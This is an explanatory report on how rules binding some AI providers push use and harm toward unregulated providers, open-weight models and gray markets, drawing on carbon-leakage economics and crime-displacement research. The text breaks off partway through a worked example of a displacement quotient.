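# Leakage of AI use to unregulated providers and jurisdictions when rules bind

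## What leakage is, and how net risk reduction differs from gross

Leakage of AI use is the movement of users from AI providers covered by a rule to providers it doesn't cover. A rule can make the services it covers much safer yet barely reduce total harm if enough of the harmful use continues elsewhere. The idea and most of its vocabulary come from climate economics, where a carbon price in one country can raise emissions in another.

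Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters, is a plain case. Parents had filed several lawsuits against it in the US, one of them over the death of a teenager. It barred under-18s from these conversations from 25 November 2025, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. Teenagers who had used the service could then stop or look for another app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenage users pleading for alternatives, and solo developers who moved to recruit them. Many of the sites the reporters reviewed require only a ticked box as proof of age, and some offer characters built around coercion or self-harm.

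This evidence doesn't show how much use moved. One developer had nearly 400 users and another claimed 100,000, but the larger platform collected no age data, and neither count separates people who came because of the ban from people who would have come anyway. Estimating leakage from an episode like this requires some definitions.

### The terms

Character.AI's ban is a *unilateral rule*, a restriction that one company or jurisdiction adopts while others do not. A *covered provider* is an AI provider that the rule binds both in law and in practice, and any other is an *uncovered provider*. A foreign service that is legally subject to a statute but ignores it without consequence is therefore uncovered. When the rule is a company's own policy, that company is the only covered provider and all its competitors are uncovered, including those in the same city.

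The *static forecast* is the simplest way to predict how much a rule will reduce harm. It multiplies existing use by the expected fall in harm per use, assuming that no user changes provider or stops. The *gross reduction* is the actual fall in harm through covered providers, whatever happens elsewhere. The *net reduction* is the gross reduction minus the harm that the rule adds at uncovered providers. A "use" can be a conversation, a task or a month of one person's activity, provided the analyst counts the same unit for covered and uncovered providers.

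The *exit share* is the share of use that leaves covered providers because of the rule. The *use leakage rate* is the share of that lost use that reappears at uncovered providers; the rest ends. The *risk ratio* is harm per use at an uncovered provider divided by harm per use at a covered provider before the rule. The *risk leakage rate* is the harm added at uncovered providers divided by the gross reduction.

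Risk leakage is the counterpart of the carbon leakage rate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, writes the same ratio for a single industry in which regulation covers only some of the firms. Once it passes 100%, global emissions would have been lower with no regulation at all. (Economists' estimates of it vary a good deal, and the next section takes them up.)

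Use leakage and risk leakage can differ widely. A user who leaves for a careful foreign competitor adds to use leakage but hardly to risk leakage. Similarly, Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* explains that a shift of production abroad does not always mean carbon leakage. That depends on how much the foreign plant emits, and a country with dirty plants on average may contain clean ones.

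### What does not count as leakage

Non-compliance occurs when a covered provider breaks the rule, or completes the paperwork but changes little. The harm then stays where the regulator has authority, and the gross reduction is smaller than the static forecast. The remedy is inspection and fines, but inspecting covered providers does not affect users who have left them.

A user who stops using AI altogether counts toward the exit share but adds no harm elsewhere. The covered provider's records do not distinguish this user from one who moved to a competitor, because in both cases the account becomes inactive. Data from covered providers alone can therefore show that use fell, but not whether or where it moved.

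A switch that would have happened anyway is even harder to separate from leakage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to two Chinese model releases, notes that some American firms moved work to Chinese models because these matched closed models on several valuable tasks at much lower prices. If Washington had tightened a rule on American providers in the same month, a simple before-and-after count would have included those firms as leakage. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry that the United Nations-backed biodiversity panel took from the IPCC, avoids this error by measuring reductions "relative to a baseline", meaning what would have happened without the policy. If 200 of 1,000 uses leave in the year after a rule, and 60 of them would have left for a cheaper service regardless, the exit share is 14%, not 20%.

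The same study of financial markets infers that switching costs are substantial, because many customers keep paying several times the open-model price. Such costs are a reason to expect modest exit shares in business use.

### Where use goes, and through which channels

Users may move to foreign services, run by companies in jurisdictions where the rules are looser or nobody enforces them. These companies may still keep logs, screen requests and answer to some authority. How well they do so compared with the covered provider varies from firm to firm, so we can infer little about the risk ratio from the fact that a service is foreign.

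An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. When users run the model on their own machines, no company can filter its output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers then lose the ability to monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall an open one. A rule that takes effect after a capable open-weight model is released therefore leaves that model available to users who move away from regulated providers.

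Open weights can push the risk ratio above one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that their safeguards are much easier to remove than those of closed models, but that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. Its concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues point out that even fewer people can do this at the frontier, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The ratio may be close to one, or below it, for an office worker who downloads a model to summarize contracts, but it can be above one for someone who removes the safeguards to plan an attack, so the average depends on which users move.

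The remaining destination is the *gray market*, where resellers sell access to an AI service to people whom the provider or its government does not allow to buy it. The resold model may be the covered provider's own, with its safeguards still running, but the provider no longer knows who the customer is. In the arithmetic, the reseller takes the place of the uncovered provider.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects roughly this kind of movement wherever governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. Demand would go to informal channels, providers outside Western rules, and models on local hardware, where auditors see little. Gomes's evidence about users is weaker than the claim. It includes a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.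 Some use evidently continues under company bans, but the survey does not show how much there was before the bans or how much of it they ended.

Use and harm reach these destinations through three channels. Users switching is the most direct, and the quickest.

Uncovered providers then respond to the new demand by improving their products or cutting prices. For example, some developers of the small companion apps that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated set out to attract users whom stricter platforms had turned away, and one built his site in three weeks. A better or cheaper uncovered service also attracts people who never used the covered one. The harm from their use is part of the harm the rule adds, but counting only the users who leave covered services would miss it. Carbon policy has a closely similar effect. When countries with a carbon policy burn less fuel, the world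 price drops, and countries without one burn more.

Investment and development can also move. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (2025), a report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes businesses that shift operations in the short term from those that shift investments in the long term. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a similar distinction for AI rules, warning that developers and the companies that rent out computing power might relocate, or might stay put and send their workloads to a laxer jurisdiction. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object to a broad tax on data centers' electricity use because it would give companies a reason to relocate.

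The case for this third channel in AI relies heavily on predictions, some from interested parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight, but disputes the premise that safety oversight slows developers that much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a more neutral argument, using a game-theoretic model of one AI provider selling to several competing firms. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits, which might slow adoption or cause the provider to leave the market. If a covered provider shuts down, all its users have to stop using AI or switch providers at once. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors such as bad advice or toxic output, so it doesn't directly apply to catastrophic misuse.

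### A worked example

Suppose people use covered providers 1,000 times a year, each use causes 1 unit of harm, and a new rule cuts harm per use to 0.4 units. The static forecast is that total harm falls by 600 units, from 1,000 to 400.

If the rule causes 200 uses to leave, the exit share is 20%. Of these, 50 end and 150 move to an uncovered provider, so the use leakage rate is 75%. Each use there does 2 units of harm, so the risk ratio is 2.

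| What happens to the use | Uses | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with a covered provider | 800 | 800 | 320 | −480 |
| Moves to an uncovered provider | 150 | 150 | 300 | +150 |
| Stops | 50 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 620 | −380 |

Covered providers caused 1,000 units of harm before the rule and cause 320 after it, so the gross reduction is 680. Harm from providers outside the rule rises by 300. The net reduction is therefore 380, a little over half the gross reduction, and the risk leakage rate is 300 divided by 680, or 44%.

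The risk leakage rate is 44%, even though three quarters of the departing use reappeared at a provider twice as harmful. Ritz splits carbon leakage into the relative dirtiness of the outside firms, the leakage of output, and the extent to which regulated firms clean up. In the terms used here, the risk leakage rate is the risk ratio times the use leakage rate (2 × 0.75 = 1.5), divided by the gross reduction per departing use (680 ÷ 200 = 3.4). The divisor is large because most of the gross reduction comes from the 800 uses that stayed and became safer. If the rule had driven away the same 200 uses and made nothing safer, the divisor would be 1 and the risk leakage rate would be 150%, because covered harm would fall by 200 while outside harm rose by 300.

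A regulator who watches only covered providers sees a reduction of 680 units, which is more than the static forecast of 600 and far more than the true effect of 380. The extra 80 units appear because the forecast assumed that the 200 uses that left would stay and go on causing 0.4 units of harm each. The regulator's figures therefore improve with every user who leaves, wherever that user goes, and a rule that leaks badly can appear to beat expectations even if nobody cheats. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, draws on the theory of complex systems to argue that AI regulation is prone to this problem, with harm seeming to shrink in the regulated domain while it grows where monitoring is weaker. The argument is general, and Paz does not estimate the size of the effect.

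### When a rule does net harm

The example generalizes. Write *k* for the fraction of the original harm per use that remains at covered providers (0.4 above), *x* for the exit share, *u* for the use leakage rate and *r* for the risk ratio. As a fraction of the original harm,

net reduction = (1 − *k*) − *x*(*ur* − *k*)

The first bracket is the static forecast, and the rest corrects for departures. Each use that leaves removes *k* units of harm from the covered total and adds *ur* units outside it on average. In the example, each departure lowers the net reduction by 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 units, so two hundred departures lower it by 220 units, from 600 to 380.

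With the other values fixed, the correction cancels the entire forecast reduction at 600 ÷ 1.1, or about 545 departures. If more than about 55% of use leaves, the rule does net harm. At the break-even point, covered harm has fallen by about 818 units and outside harm has risen by the same amount, so a regulator looking only at its own records would see an improvement of more than 80% even though total harm is unchanged.

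Not every rule has such a point. If *u* times *r* is below 1, total harm falls even when everybody leaves, and if it is below *k*, departures increase the net reduction. Under an outright ban like Character.AI's, all use by the banned group leaves, so *k* drops out. The ban lowers total harm from that group only if *u* times *r* is less than 1, and neither number is known for Character.AI. For example, if half of the banned conversations resumed on sites twice as harmful, total harm from the group stayed the same; if a quarter did, it halved.

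A policy can also stay below the break-even point and achieve very little. Resources for the Future describes a hypothetical policy that cuts emissions by 100 metric tons in one country and raises them by 95 in another. Emissions fall by 5 metric tons overall, but hardly any policymaker would want such a policy.

The formula treats every use as equally harmful, an assumption dropped in the later section on scenario analysis. It also ignores new users attracted by an improved outside service. Thirty extra uses by these newcomers, at 2 units of harm each, would raise outside harm in the example to 360 and cut the net reduction to 320.

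A rule can also reduce harm outside its reach, an effect called *negative leakage*. The sign is a matter of convention. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry from the United Nations program on forests, says that leakage can be "positive" when good practices spread beyond a project. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis describe one way negative leakage can arise with carbon. A taxed industry replaces fuel with capital drawn from an untaxed industry, which then shrinks and emits less.

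In AI, the more likely route is a common standard. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether European rules would lead companies to also change the products they offer outside Europe, which they call a de facto Brussels Effect. There are at least signs of interest outside Europe. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), 47% of the companies that cite the EU's AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. But citing the Act doesn't show that a company has made its products safer, and many of these companies may sell in Europe and so fall under the Act there anyway.

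Even a small improvement of this kind can substantially increase the net reduction, because it applies to all outside use and not only to the part that moved. Suppose uncovered providers already handled 500 uses at 2 units of harm each, and the rule led them to cut harm per use to 1.8 units. With the 150 uses that moved, outside harm would rise from 1,000 to 1,170 units, an increase of 170 instead of 300. The net reduction would then be 510 units instead of 380.

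People who stop using AI because of a rule also lose whatever the use was worth to them, and that loss has to be weighed against the reduction in harm. In Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions*, researchers who studied young people's experiments with chatbots accept that Character.AI's ban was an attempt to keep teenagers safe but regret that it also ended creative and playful projects. In the worked example, 50 uses stop. If each was worth more than 7.6 units to the user, measured on the same scale as the harm, that loss alone would outweigh the net reduction of 380. The people behind the 150 uses that moved had preferred the covered provider until the rule changed it, so most of them probably ended up with something they liked less, though a few may have found that a model on their own machine keeps their data private or handles their language better.

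## Carbon pricing: how economists define and estimate leakage

Economists have estimated carbon leakage since the early 1990s, first by simulating policies nobody had yet adopted and later by measuring the effects of real ones. The forecasts have mostly been higher than the measurements, and the reasons matter for forecasting leakage from an AI rule.

Economists define the leakage rate, which the previous section borrowed for AI, as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act divided by the fall inside them. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, measure both changes against a business-as-usual scenario.

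### How emissions move

The *competitiveness channel* operates through trade. A carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in the countries that adopt it. Steelmakers there must charge more or earn less, and they lose some customers, at home and in export markets, to foreign competitors who pay no carbon price. Foreign output and emissions then rise, even if no plant moves abroad.

The *investment channel* is slower. A company whose furnace needs replacing may build the new one abroad. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) treats this as the long-run form of the competitiveness channel. The investment channel deserves separate attention because the evidence for it is different.

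The *fuel-price channel* works through the world price of fuel and does not depend on steel or any other manufactured product. When countries with a carbon policy burn less fuel, the world price drops and other countries burn more. How much more depends on how fuel producers react. If producers kept output the same at any price, other countries would burn all the fuel the first group gave up, whereas if producers cut output as soon as the price dipped, other countries would burn little extra. The IPCC (2007) describes a model by Kuik and Gerlagh in which lower world energy prices are the main reason for leakage of about 11%.

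Chen and colleagues also count *internal leakage*, which occurs within a single jurisdiction. Some carbon markets cover only firms above a threshold, and two of the studies in their review conclude that this partial coverage pushes resources toward exempt firms that pollute more.

### A formula for leakage

Big simulations make it hard to see which assumption produces which result. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derived a formula simple enough to work by hand. In their case, a policy pays landowners to stop logging certain forests. Buyers still want timber, so its price rises, and owners of other forests cut more trees. The leakage rate is the carbon released by that extra logging divided by the carbon saved in the reserve:

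leakage = *γce* ÷ [*e* − *E*(1 + *γφ*)]

Here *e* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which owners of other forests raise their harvest when the price goes up by 1%. *E* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases after the same price rise, which is negative because buyers purchase less. *φ* is the reserve's former harvest as a fraction of the harvest from all other forests. *γ* measures how well other timber replaces the reserve's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). *c* is the carbon released per unit of timber cut elsewhere, relative to the carbon saved per unit left standing.

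Suppose other forests supply 1,000 loads of timber a year and the reserve used to supply 100, so that *φ* is 0.1. Set *e* to 1, *E* to −1, and both *γ* and *c* to 1. Closing the reserve leaves buyers 100 loads short. For each 1% rise in price, the other forests supply 10 more loads and buyers, who used to buy 1,100, buy 11 fewer. A rise of just under 4.8% closes the gap, with the other forests supplying about 48 more loads and buyers buying about 52 fewer. Leakage is therefore about 48%. Changing one value at a time gives the following results.

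| Change from the base case | Leakage |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Other suppliers respond twice as strongly to price (*e* = 2) | 65% |
| Buyers respond twice as strongly to price (*E* = −2) | 31% |
| Other timber is only half a substitute (*γ* = 0.5) | 24% |
| Other forests lose twice the carbon per load (*c* = 2) | 95% |
| The reserve is five times as large (*φ* = 0.5) | 40% |

Leakage is high when outside suppliers can easily produce more and buyers are unwilling to go without. (In the fuel-price channel, responsive suppliers have the opposite effect. The policy there removes buyers from the market, and responsive suppliers react by producing less.)

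The last row shows that a small reserve leaks less timber in total than a large one, but a larger share of what it saves. This goes against a common argument that small projects can ignore leakage because they barely affect the market. Murray and colleagues extend the point to small countries. If a minor timber exporter closes a forest, the world price hardly changes, so loggers elsewhere in that country have no reason to cut more. The rest of the world has ample timber to fill the gap, so the leakage is all abroad, where the country's own statistics do not record it.

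A lack of close substitutes for a product can also make leakage worse when the product is available elsewhere. Mahogany has few close substitutes but grows in many places. If one mahogany forest is protected, buyers who insist on mahogany will look for another site rather than accept a different wood.

Murray and colleagues checked the formula against the US government's restrictions on logging in the Pacific Northwest in the 1990s, which cut the harvest from public land there by about 85%. Wear and Murray had estimated that private owners in the West replaced 43% of the lost timber. Including the rest of the US raised the figure to 58%, and including Canada raised it to 84%. The formula gives 87%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 84% and the elasticities in the formula come from the same statistical model of the lumber market. The rise from 43% to 84% is more informative,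 because it shows that an analyst who counted only the West would have missed about half the leakage.

Those figures measure timber leakage, and carbon leakage can be quite different. In a larger simulation, Murray and colleagues found carbon leakage of 16% from protecting old forests in the Pacific Northwest and 68% from protecting forests in the south-central states. The rates differ partly because northwestern forests hold more carbon. Protecting them shifts logging to forests that hold less, while protecting southern forests can shift logging to the Northwest. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, a more recent study, also concludes that displaced harvest is a poor proxy for displaced carbon.

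### Forecasts

Most forecasts of leakage from carbon prices use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate the whole economy and adjust prices until supply matches demand in every market. The modeler runs the simulation with and without the policy and compares emissions.

Estimates of leakage depend on the modeler's assumptions, so the Energy Modeling Forum, an international group of researchers, had several teams run the same scenarios on the same data. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) reports the results. In the main scenario, a coalition of developed countries acts alone and reduces global emissions by 10%. Estimated leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. Because the teams used the same data and policy, the spread must come from differences between their models.

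Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 modeling studies published between 2004 and 2012. Without any measure to prevent leakage, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. This mean is close to the Forum's 12% but does not independently confirm it, because 14 of the 25 studies appeared in the journal issue devoted to the Forum's comparison. Branger and Quirion also point out that modelers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their settings, which may make the published estimates more similar.

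Chen and colleagues get a much higher mean of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. Their sample includes more models of single industries or of the energy sector, and leakage in the general equilibrium models was about 17 percentage points lower than in the others. They also found that leakage falls by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of global emissions that the policy covers. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through the competitiveness channel falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

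The best-known extreme forecast comes from *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005), which found leakage rates as high as 130%. Many models assume that buyers treat steel from different countries as different products and are slow to switch between them. Babiker assumed that the products are identical, that a few large firms dominate the industry and react to one another, and that a firm's cost per tonne falls as it produces more. Under these assumptions, a modest carbon price can shift a lot of production abroad. When a regulated firm loses some customers, it produces less, so its cost per tonne rises and it loses more customers, while its foreign competitors grow and their costs fall. If the foreign plants are also dirtier, total emissions can rise.

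The IPCC considered very high leakage unlikely in practice. It cites a review by Sijm and colleagues, who argue that transport costs, local market conditions, product differences and incomplete information favor local producers. Energy-intensive industries that trade internationally accounted for only 15–20% of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions, so very high leakage would require most of the savings to come from those industries moving abroad. Governments have usually exempted or protected them before that could happen. High forecasts are more plausible for a single exposed industry. Ritz estimated leakage of 25–30% or much more for European steel, unless regulated firms made their production substantially cleaner.

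### Measurements

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) describe *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* as the first empirical evaluation of leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding targets for most industrialized countries but none for developing ones. For 12 industries, they calculated the carbon emitted in producing the goods that 40 countries traded with one another between 1995 and 2007. Countries that accept a target may differ from the rest in other ways, so the analysis controls for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year. They estimated that committed countries imported about 8% more carbon from uncommitted ones than they would have without their commitments, and that those imports were about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood.

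This is good evidence that leakage happened. It does not give a leakage rate, because an 8% rise in imported carbon could be large or small compared with the cut in domestic emissions. The result also depends on the assumption that committed countries had stricter climate policies, which Aichele and Felbermayr concede is hard to test rigorously.

Studies of the EU's carbon market, the EU Emissions Trading System, have mostly found less leakage. Power plants and factories in the system need a permit for each tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell permits. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for changes in the carbon content and the value of trade. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strictly the system treated each industry. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for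 carbon leaks in multinational companies*, followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. Such companies should find it easiest to shift production because they already have plants abroad, but the study found no sign that they had moved emissions out of Europe.

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, did find a shift. They combined the locations of multinationals' African subsidiaries with geographic data on emissions. When a company's European operations faced higher carbon prices, emissions from its African subsidiaries rose. The companies also invested less in Europe, but their worldwide investment did not change. The two findings about multinationals can both be right, since an increase in Africa could be too small to show up in companies' worldwide emissions.

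Recent work from the OECD, the rich countries' economic organization, estimates actual leakage rates. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, which uses data from 140 countries, includes a rough calculation that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts from carbon prices at cement and steel plants. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimates a separate rate for each combination of country and manufacturing industry. The median is only about 3%, but the average is 14% because a few combinations leak heavily, especially in small open economies and in basic metals. That average is no lower than Branger and Quirion's mean forecast, so the gap between forecasts and measurements may be narrower than the earlier European studies suggested.

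Chen and colleagues excluded studies with a serious risk of bias and pooled the remaining measurements by channel. For international trade, the pooled effect was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09, so they could not distinguish it from zero. The result for transfers within companies was similar. The effect on investment was clearly positive, however, with evidence from France, Germany and China's regional pilot markets. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on the German energy transition, reports an analysis that found little investment leakage from Germany, and especially little in energy-intensive industries, where relocation is expensive.

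### Why the two kinds of estimate differ

The usual explanation is that the real policies were milder than the simulated ones. AMO, a Czech think tank, attributes the limited leakage from the EU to low or moderate carbon prices between 2005 and 2020 and to generous free permits. A steelmaker that gets most of its permits free pays for few of its emissions, so it has little reason to raise prices or leave. Many of the measurements therefore measure the leakage that remained after governments had acted to prevent it. A VoxEU column warns that these measurements may be a poor guide to future leakage, because permit prices have risen considerably and the EU is issuing fewer permits.

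Low prices cannot be the whole explanation. The average price in China's pilot markets was about $5 per tonne, yet researchers found that companies there moved emissions and investment to unregulated places. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the carbon price also had almost no effect on the leakage rate. This is plausible because the rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, and a higher price raises both by driving out more production and reducing more domestic emissions.

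The two methods also count different kinds of leakage. Simulations include the fuel-price channel, but trade studies miss much of it because they typically compare regulated countries or industries with unregulated ones, and a fall in the world price of coal affects both. Aichele and Felbermayr explicitly leave this channel out. Many simulation models, however, assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they exclude leakage through investment, which researchers have since observed. Overall leakage can therefore be substantial even when the measured rate for trade is near zero.

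Forecasts and measurements of leakage agree best for electricity. California and a group of northeastern states put a price on carbon from power generation, and their utilities can import power from neighboring states over existing lines. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Caron and colleagues that predicts 45% leakage from California's market. Measurements from the Northeast also suggest more generation outside the regulated area, much of it from gas plants, but the pooled estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

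### Spillovers and overlapping policies

Leakage can also be negative. When a carbon price leads companies to develop cleaner technology, firms in countries without a carbon price may adopt it too and emit less. A company may also apply what it has learned to all its sites. Sadayuki and Arimura studied the carbon markets in Tokyo and neighboring Saitama and found, according to Chen and colleagues, that companies with regulated facilities also cut emissions at facilities that the schemes did not cover.

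How often this outweighs ordinary leakage is unclear. Few of the 25 modeling studies that Chen and colleagues pooled provide much evidence on it, because most focus on trade and energy. The OECD's estimates for manufacturing suggest that the type of policy matters, since support for technology tends to lower the carbon intensity of a country's imports.

Another effect can cancel an emission cut without any leakage to unregulated firms. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2021) studies cases where one country adds its own policy on top of a wider carbon price. Suppose a member of the EU's carbon market closes a coal plant. If the total number of permits is fixed, the plant's permits go to other firms, which then emit the same amount. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, and it is 100% under a fixed cap, as the EU had before 2018. Under a carbon tax it is zero,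 because closing the plant does not entitle anyone else to emit more. Many markets now have caps that partly adjust, so their waterbed effect lies in between. An AI rule that sets a safety standard for each provider resembles the tax, since one provider's improvement does not give another permission to do more harm.

### Border carbon adjustment

A government can try to reduce leakage through *border carbon adjustment*, which charges imports the carbon price that domestic producers pay. In its full form, the policy also refunds the carbon price on exports so that domestic firms can compete abroad. In the Energy Modeling Forum's comparison, border carbon adjustment lowered mean leakage from 12% to 8%. Branger and Quirion found that it reduced leakage by 6 percentage points with other assumptions held constant.

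Much of the remaining leakage comes from fuel prices, which a charge on traded goods barely affects. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Do border carbon adjustments help reduce global emissions?* (2024) reports economist Thomas Rutherford's view that these adjustments could lower leakage from 25% to between 15% and 20%, but cannot control how the fossil fuel market responds. They also move costs onto other countries. In the Forum's models, the coalition's economic losses were three times those of outside countries when there was no border adjustment, and about equal to them when there was one.

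The EU's version is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. According to Hungarian Conservative's *Addressing Carbon Leakage in the EU*, a trial phase ran from 2023 to 2025 and the definitive phase began on 1 January 2026. The scheme covers iron, steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity, and exempts importers of up to 50 tonnes a year from some obligations. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to some products further down the supply chain. Without the extension, a foreign manufacturer could avoid the charge on steel by exporting finished goods made from it.

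The EU's border carbon adjustment gradually replaces free permits and has no refund for exports. The German Environment Agency (2026) explains that European producers will increasingly pay for carbon on all their output, including exports, and may lose foreign customers to competitors in countries with weaker climate policies. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, expects uncertainty about this to sustain pressure for free permits. In the published version of *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), Branger and Quirion identify export refunds and coverage of all sectors as the features that reduce leakage most. The EU's scheme has neither, so the model results probably overstate how much it will reduce leakage.

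### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Some of these results do not depend on anything specific to carbon. A rule that covers more of the market should leak less. A small country's rule may leak proportionally more than a large country's, with nearly all of the leakage missing from the small country's own records. As in the mahogany example, someone who wants a chatbot without filters may accept nothing else but can choose among many providers.

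The forest formula also applies to open-weight AI models. Once a model is public, another download costs almost nothing, so supply can expand without any rise in price. In the formula, *e* becomes very large and leakage approaches *γ* times *c*. Here *γ* corresponds to the use leakage rate and *c* to the risk ratio, and their product determines whether an outright ban reduces harm. In the timber example, higher prices made buyers give up on 52 of the 100 missing loads, so those loads did not leak. With free downloads, no price rise deters users. Hosted services, by contrast, need chips to serve each user, so a sudden influx could make them slower or more expensive.

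The comparison between carbon leakage and AI leakage fails most seriously in measuring harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Foreign plants may emit more per tonne of steel, but analysts can estimate those emissions from fuel and production records and add them up. The harm from a use of AI varies with the user's intentions and the provider's safeguards, and no comparable records exist for either.

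Sijm and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting little carbon leakage, including transport costs, differences between products and incomplete information. The last two also apply to AI, but software has no transport costs. Moving a steel plant takes years and a lot of capital, whereas a user can change AI providers without building anything. Low measured leakage from European heavy industry is therefore weak evidence that AI rules will cause little leakage. Electricity, which flows easily between American states, is probably a better guide than steel. Babiker's assumptions also look less far-fetched for AI than for steel, since a few large developers spread heavy training costs over many users, and their products are close substitutes for many tasks.

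Umweltbundesamt expects carbon prices to cause only moderate leakage from data centers, even though companies can cheaply move AI computing to another country over the internet. AI companies can pass the extra cost on to customers, and data protection rules and the companies' own climate commitments keep some of the work where it is. These factors might keep a company from moving its computing to save on electricity, but few of them would stop a user from going elsewhere for something the covered provider now refuses to do.

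The remedies for carbon leakage transfer poorly to AI. Free permits protect an industry from foreign competition without removing its reason to cut emissions, because a firm that pollutes less can sell the permits it saves. An AI provider exempted from a safety rule has no similar incentive to reduce harm, so exempting the providers most likely to lose users would reduce leakage mainly by giving up the harm reduction the rule was meant to achieve. Border charges don't transfer either, because a chatbot conversation doesn't pass through customs as a shipment of steel does. The nearest equivalent is to apply the rule to every provider that serves the country's residents, wherever it is based, as the EU's AI Act does.

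## Policing, blocked websites and age checks: displacement measured outside AI

Carbon leakage mostly involves firms and markets, while AI leakage depends more on what individuals do when a service they use changes or closes to them. Criminologists and economists have studied similar decisions by offenders, film pirates, members of banned forums and viewers of pornography. The share who moved elsewhere ranged from almost none to nearly all. Some studies measure harm, others measure use, and one measures only searches, which show interest in a site but not visits to it.

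### Crime

When police crack down on one street, offenders may move to the next. Criminologists call this *displacement*. In the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, crime also falls in places the police did not target, which corresponds to negative leakage.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. These gave 574 observations, because one evaluation could look for several kinds of displacement, such as a move to another place or a switch to another type of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

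The 26% is the share of observations in which reviewers saw evidence consistent with any amount of displacement, not a leakage rate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police, advises treating such figures only as a general guide. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement with the project's benefits. Where crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the project.

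Research on hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places with the most crime, gives similar results. Across 65 studies, 27 of them randomized experiments, 62 of 78 tests showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where researchers measured nearby areas, these tended to improve too. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also concludes that displacement is uncommon.

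Bowers and Johnson introduced a way to measure the size of the effect in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. Their *weighted displacement quotient* compares the area the police target with a surrounding buffer zone, where displaced crime would be likely to appear, and with a comparison area that the project does not affect:

quotient = (*D*ₐ/*C*ₐ − *D*ᵦ/*C*ᵦ) ÷ (*R*ₐ/*C*ₐ − *R*ᵦ/*C*ᵦ)

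*R*, *D* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the target area, the buffer zone and the comparison area. The subscript *a* means after the project and *β* means before it. Dividing by *C* removes changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 120 |
| Buffer | 100 | 99 |
| Comparison | 1,000 | 900 |

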